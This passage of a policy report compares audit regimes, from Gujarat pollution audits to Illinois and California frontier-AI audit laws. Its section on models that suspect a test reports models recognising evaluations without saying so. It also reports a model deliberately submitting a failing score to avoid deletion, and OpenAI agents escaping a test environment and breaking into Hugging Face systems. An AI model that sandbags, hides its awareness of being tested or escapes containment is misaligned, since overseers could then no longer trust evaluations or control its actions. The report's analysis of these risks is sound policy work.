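METR had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), and again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Compliance audits also check whether a company has crossed its own threshold, so access to such data could change an audit's result.

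The extra access came with redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, to keep it from helping other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The Act gives an Illinois auditor no such right, because the company itself describes the redactions. Adding this right would have few drawbacks and would show readers which conclusions they have to take on trust.

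### Models that suspect a test

A test result is useful only if the model behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently once in use.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

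The figure makes a clean result weaker evidence, but it does not prove that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and one that constantly suspects tests may also suspect them during real work and behave equally well there.

Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 2% of cases when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. An auditor runs 1,000 test cases and the model is suspicious in 960 of them. Only the other 40 can reveal the problem, and the chance that the auditor sees nothing wrong is

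0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%.

If the model had not suspected a test in any of the 1,000 cases, the auditor would have expected about 20 dangerous responses and would almost certainly have seen some. Finding none in 1,000 cases normally limits the true rate to about 0.3%, but if the model suspected a test in all but 40 of them, the limit is about 7%. If the model suspects a test in only 10% of its real work, it will behave dangerously in 1.8% of real cases.

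Discarding the cases in which the model mentions a test isn't enough, because the model may suspect a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. That model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said it was aware of being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The 80% and 2.3% figures may measure different things, since a model might recognise a test when asked without having thought about it before. Still, an auditor who relied on what the model wrote could greatly underestimate how often it knew it was being tested.

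A model can also hide its capabilities. IAPS describes an experiment in which a model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Such behavior would undermine frameworks that rely on capability thresholds. In the 200-question example, a model that could answer 70% might score 55%, and the company would release it without safeguards while fully complying with its framework.

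One limitation listed in Anthropic's report is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The Illinois law doesn't require frameworks to address this problem. It does require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. This exception avoids a large number of reports about deliberately provoked deception, but the state may not learn of a warning sign until the deception occurs in real use.

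An auditor could compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its real work, or remove the clues that make a test look artificial and see whether the model behaves differently. Developers typically already use one model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. But according to AISI, several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, so records of real use help but do not solve the problem.

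### Who could do these audits

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, its representative told a legislative committee that AI auditing lacks objective standards and professional frameworks for judging an auditor's quality, and that a register without clear standards would create distrust. The final law partly accounts for a possible lack of standards by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

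Supporters expect the laws to help create the missing profession. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which backed AB 1405, told the same committee that business could not work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could provide similar confidence in AI. An analysis for the California State Assembly argued that the register would promote a young industry and help California develop good auditing practices. Supporters of SB 813 also say the alternative is to rely on developers to judge their own safeguards, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

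Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept records and gave the right people authority is close to what accountants already do, so the Chamber's objection is fairly weak for such audits. The objection is much stronger for audits that decide whether a model is misaligned, which Illinois does not require. Those audits need methods that researchers are still developing, and a register will not supply them.

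Even firms with little expertise of their own could qualify as auditors under the Illinois law. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm could meet that part of the test by hiring a few consultants. Such a firm might check the paperwork competently but avoid hard technical judgements, as some platform auditors did when they withheld opinions.

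The audits require few specialists. If Illinois covered ten companies and each audit needed six specialists, as many people as METR has inside Anthropic, 60 would be enough even if all the audits took place at once. Finding 60 who are independent would be harder, because much of the relevant experience comes from working for these same companies. Illinois has no waiting period for former employees and only requires the auditor to list the conflicts of interest of those involved.

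Illinois's first audits can begin in January 2028, the same month that California's criteria for verification organisations are due and a year before California's register has to open. Companies will therefore probably choose their first auditors before either state has a tested way to tell good auditors from bad ones. Illinois could reduce this problem by publishing its own minimum qualifications during 2027 or by asking California to share its draft criteria early.

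## What the nine cases share and where they differ

The table compares the nine cases, with the EU and Illinois rules as they will be once they apply.

| What is checked | How often | By whom | Who pays | Pass mark | What the public sees | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in China | Before launch and after important updates | Provider; officials check the papers | Provider | 90% safe answers | Name and filing number | Provider may not get a filing number |
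| High-risk AI in the EU | Before sale and after substantial changes; some certificates expire after four or five years | Provider, or a notified body for some systems | Provider | Chosen by the provider | Declared accuracy | Correction, or loss of the certificate |
| Large platforms in the EU | Yearly | Outside auditor | Platform | No figure; a verdict on each duty | Redacted report | Platform follows the advice or explains why not; the Commission can investigate |
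| Hiring software in New York City | Yearly | Outside auditor | Employer or software company | None | Summary with impact ratios | Nothing under this law |
| Face recognition in the US and Britain | No fixed interval | Mostly government laboratories | Mostly government | None | Error rates, in Britain after a long delay | In Washington State, a 90-day plan to reduce unfair differences |
| Prescribing AI in Utah | Every case at first, then samples | Doctors, under state oversight | Company | 95% agreement with doctors (Nolla) | Contracts and some results | Checks stay strict; the state can end the trial |
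| Driverless cars in the US | After crashes, complaints or news reports | Regulator, using company data | Government and company | None | Redacted crash reports, recall papers | Recall |
| Large banks in the EU | At least every three years | Outside testers, with supervisors following | Bank | None | No results | Repair plan |
| Frontier developers in Illinois | Yearly | Outside auditor | Developer | No figure; "substantially complied" or not | Summary and redacted report | No automatic penalty; the Attorney General can sue |

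### Who chooses and pays the auditor

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The scale runs from self-review to auditors who are appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and have enforceable rights of access. Most outside audits of algorithms fall in between, because the audited company pays for them.

The best evidence that this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups.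 One group kept the old system. For the other, they worked with the regulator to change four things over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) that covered the cost of proper measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

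The engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from hiring better auditors.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The average is sensitive to a few extreme readings in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings shrank the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

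Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that officials cannot choose who audits whom. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since prescribed random assignment in national rules but left the fees to later guidelines.

AI auditors face the same conflict of interest. After a critical report, for example, X switched to an auditor that withheld its conclusions on every duty under investigation. The experiment, however, relied on repeat measurements, which only some AI audits allow. A second engineer can sample the same pipe, and a second tester can recalculate an impact ratio or rerun a face recognition test. But if two auditors disagree about whether a developer "substantially complied" with its safety framework, no measurement can settle the matter.

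Gujarat's regulator also threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. That probably explains why the dirtiest plants cleaned up once they expected honest audits. More honest audits in New York might change less, because the audit law doesn't penalize an employer for even a very low impact ratio.

The four changes were also made together, so the experiment cannot show what each would achieve alone. The EU's platform rules and the Illinois law ban fees that depend on the result, but the audited company still chooses its next auditor. Duflo and colleagues argue that even rechecks give auditors weak incentives if a reputation for leniency still brings them business.

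New York City would be a good place to try the whole package because it has many employers and a standard calculation. The city could assign auditors, fix the fee and recalculate 20% of audits from the original records. An auditor who falsified ten audits in a year would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one rechecked. The package would not solve the problem of missing demographic data.

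Illinois would have more trouble assigning auditors at random because qualified auditors are scarce. It could still appoint them from a short list and collect their fees from developers. According to Cooley (2026), large developers already have to help pay for administering the state's law.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. Weil compares auditors chosen by developers to the credit-rating agencies that were under pressure to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to be accurate. Weil concedes that this fails for the most extreme catastrophes, which no insurer could afford to cover. Those are among the risks that concern Illinois most, so insurance could support a public audit there but not replace it.

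An auditor can be financially independent and still share the company's blind spots, for example if it uses the same AI model to do the audit. Suppose that the company misses a fault with probability a, the auditor misses it with probability b, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss it is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

If two checks each miss 10% of faults independently, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5%. A rule on who pays the auditor does not reduce that correlation.

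### Fixed dates, major changes and continuous monitoring

If a provider updates its software every eight weeks, a yearly audit describes the version in use for at most 8 weeks out of 52, or about 15% of the time. For an audit every three years, the share is about 5%. These figures assume that the report comes out on the same day as the audited version. A large EU platform publishes its report three months after the audit, so with eight-week updates the audited version would have been out of use for at least five weeks by then.

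Many updates change little, and findings about a company's procedures can stay true through dozens of versions. But readers can only judge whether a finding still applies if they know which version the auditor examined. CDT (2025), a US digital rights group, recommends that auditors disclose this.

The main advantage of fixed dates is that everyone can see when an audit is overdue, but they also let the company prepare. Plant operators in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, just as a software company could delay a risky update until after the audit.

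A rule that requires a new audit after a major change fits software better, but someone has to decide which changes are major. For Chinese chatbots and European hiring tools, the provider mostly decides. Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates raises a loan tool's miss rate by half a percentage point, no single update looks important, but together they raise it by five points. To prevent this, the rule should require each new version to be compared with the last audited version, not the one just before it.

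Weil suggests concrete triggers for insurers, such as a new frontier training run, the release of a model's weights, or abilities beyond those already evaluated. These are easier to verify than whether a change is "important", but they would not cover a change in who uses the system.

Continuous monitoring can catch such changes within days, but it produces false alarms. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Lowering the weekly chance to 0.1% cuts the yearly chance to about 5%, but real faults then have to be larger or last longer to trigger an alarm. The company usually runs the monitor itself, and the monitor counts only what its designers chose.

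Kim and colleagues favour checks throughout a system's life, including before launch, because early faults are usually cheaper to correct. They tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing tool. These two trials are not enough to show that the method prevents harm over the years.

The three approaches work best together. A yearly audit could set the minimum, with a short retest at each update and a new full audit if the results differ too much from those of the last audit. Updates every eight weeks would mean six or seven retests a year. Auditors could automate much of this work, as long as they keep replacing the test questions so that the provider cannot train on them.

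### Pass marks or disclosure

When an audit has no pass mark, a bad result matters only if someone reads it and can act on it. A police force choosing face recognition software can use NIST's error rates to reject a weak product, but a job applicant who finds a poor impact ratio on an employer's website can do little except apply elsewhere or sue.

But a pass mark also gives companies and their auditors a number to aim for. Under Gujarat's old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for soot and dust were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. When the engineers measured the same plants, only 19% of readings fell in that range. Auditors had apparently made up results that were good enough to pass without looking suspicious.

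Regulators can use this habit to find false reports. If New York adopted 0.8 as a minimum impact ratio and hundreds of audits then reported ratios just above it, the city could recheck those audits first.

A pass-or-fail result can also hide progress. In the Gujarat experiment, the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance. A regulator who looked only at passes would have missed the large reductions at the dirtiest plants. Auditors should therefore report the measured level even where a pass mark exists.

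For frontier AI, the dispute is about what the government should define. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares proposals from OpenAI, Anthropic and members of Congress. Under the Anthropic and congressional proposals, a federal centre would set the safety outcomes that developers must achieve, while OpenAI's proposal would have it set only the audit method. Fathom, which campaigns for licensed auditors, prefers that the centre set outcomes because they define what "safe enough" means.

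A numerical limit would be better if experts knew how to measure the outcome. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warns that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. A numerical limit on catastrophic risk would therefore suggest a precision that nobody has. Lawmakers have much less reason to avoid a number for error rates that testers can count, such as false matches.

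A threshold can also trigger a duty to act instead of a ban. Washington State's 90-day repair plan for face recognition works this way. New York could require any employer with a ratio below 0.8 to explain it or test an alternative within a set time. A small employer whose sample gave a low ratio by chance would then have to investigate but could keep using the tool.

### Publication or confidentiality

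Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as a bank's weaknesses or test questions still in use. But secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason applies.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives an example of how far a company can control an outside inquiry. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

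*Required Evaluations* (2024), by NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on technology policy, lists a proposal to let auditors ask specific questions instead of receiving all the data. This could protect secrets and save money, but the OpenAI case shows why the audited company should not be able to veto the questions. An auditor who can ask follow-up questions may find a fault that nobody expected at the start.

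More test data can sometimes make up for less access. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models that treated two groups differently by known amounts, then measured how well simulated auditors could estimate the gap. The number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more than access to the model's internal workings. A company that refuses to open its model could therefore offer a bias auditor many more queries.

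In another experiment, a developer sometimes passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another, and more queries did not make up for a lack of internal access. The experiments used small artificial models, so the results are weak evidence of how many queries would replace internal access to a commercial system.

The public and the regulator do not need to see the same report. Illinois makes developers keep the full report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see it. Officials should have that right. The public report could leave out attack details and trade secrets but should still state the model version tested, the methods, the main results and what the auditor could not examine.

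### The case for compulsory outside audits

Supporters argue that companies know far more about their systems than anyone else and have reasons to keep quiet about faults. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares safety disclosures without audits to a law that makes companies publish their accounts but lets nobody check them. Under such a law, investors could read Walmart's reported income but could not know whether it was right.

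Voluntary audits help less than required ones because companies with something to hide can decline them. One commenter told NTIA that the market probably rewards lax audits, so the government has to protect auditors' independence. NTIA favours required evaluations where the risk warrants them.

Insurers and investors could also insist on audits without a new law, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). They would probably do so where they expect to bear the losses themselves. They have less reason to care about an applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool, or a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer anyway. The case for a legal duty is therefore strongest where the harm falls on people who have no contract with the company.

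### The case for internal assessment and inspections

A company's own engineers know the system best, and they can test it every day and correct faults before release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's dangerous abilities and then its safeguards, and outsiders confirm or add to their work "where appropriate". Other business groups told NTIA that companies should assess themselves, or that the law should require internal impact assessments but not outside audits, partly because there are no accepted standards for auditors yet.

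A power to inspect is supposed to keep such assessments honest. Whether it does depends on how often officials use it. If a company saves S by skipping proper tests, and pays a fine F when officials catch it, the threat works on purely financial grounds only if

chance of being caught > S/F.

If skipping the tests saves €100,000 and the fine is €1 million, officials would have to catch more than one offender in ten for the expected fine to exceed the savings. They could plausibly do that with a few large banks, but not with thousands of employers whose hiring tools no official has ever seen.

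Gujarat's experience shows the risk of relying on inspections. The state's High Court introduced outside audits in 1996 because inspections seemed to have failed, and the regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants. The first audits were also unreliable, but the experiment showed how to improve them. Internal assessment with inspections is a reasonable choice for low-risk systems and for regulators with enough staff, but it amounts to self-regulation where officials rarely visit.

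### The danger of false assurance

Some critics of weak audits want more scrutiny. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that badly designed outside assessments could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. It cites the audit required by New York's hiring law as an example of one too narrow to change much.

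Under Gujarat's old system, a pass was weak evidence that a plant was within the limit for soot and dust. Auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but the engineers' readings were above it at 59%. Out of every 100 plants, 7 failed the audit. Even if all 7 were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 that passed, or 56%. A pass therefore lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit, at best, from 59% to 56%.

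An audit like that is worse than none if buyers, courts or officials become less careful because of it. Weil adds that the danger grows when a pass also protects the company from lawsuits. But the experiment weakens the case for abandoning audits, because better incentives removed most of the false passes within two years. Governments should therefore be cautious about attaching legal benefits to a pass, and should promptly recheck a random sample.

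### The cost, especially for small firms

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told NTIA that an audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Others replied that this is small compared with the cost of developing AI, and that costs vary widely with a company's size and the complexity of its data. The main expenses include technical and legal experts, labelled test data and computing power.

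Specialists are expensive. AVERI, a non-profit institute that Brundage founded to promote outside audits, wants to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune. That is about $460,000 per person per year, covering salaries and all other expenses.

A fixed cost burdens small firms the most. A $200,000 audit would take 10% of revenue from a start-up with $2 million in sales, but only 0.04% from the smallest developer that Illinois covers. If every provider had to buy the same deep audit, some small firms would leave the market and large ones would face less competition.

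Lawmakers can avoid most of this by matching the audit to the risk and sharing the work. If 500 employers use the same hiring tool, one $200,000 audit costs each of them $400, and each then only has to check its own cut-off and results. NTIA also lists shared standards, help with compliance, and greater use of companies' internal checks as ways to save money.

A cheap audit can waste money if the auditor doesn't do all the work. Gujarat's plants paid their own auditors an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often had not taken all the measurements they reported. The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, and the researchers tentatively valued the cleaner air and water at $7,300. Those figures depend on strong assumptions and do not carry over to AI, where nobody has yet made a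 comparable estimate of the harm better audits prevent.
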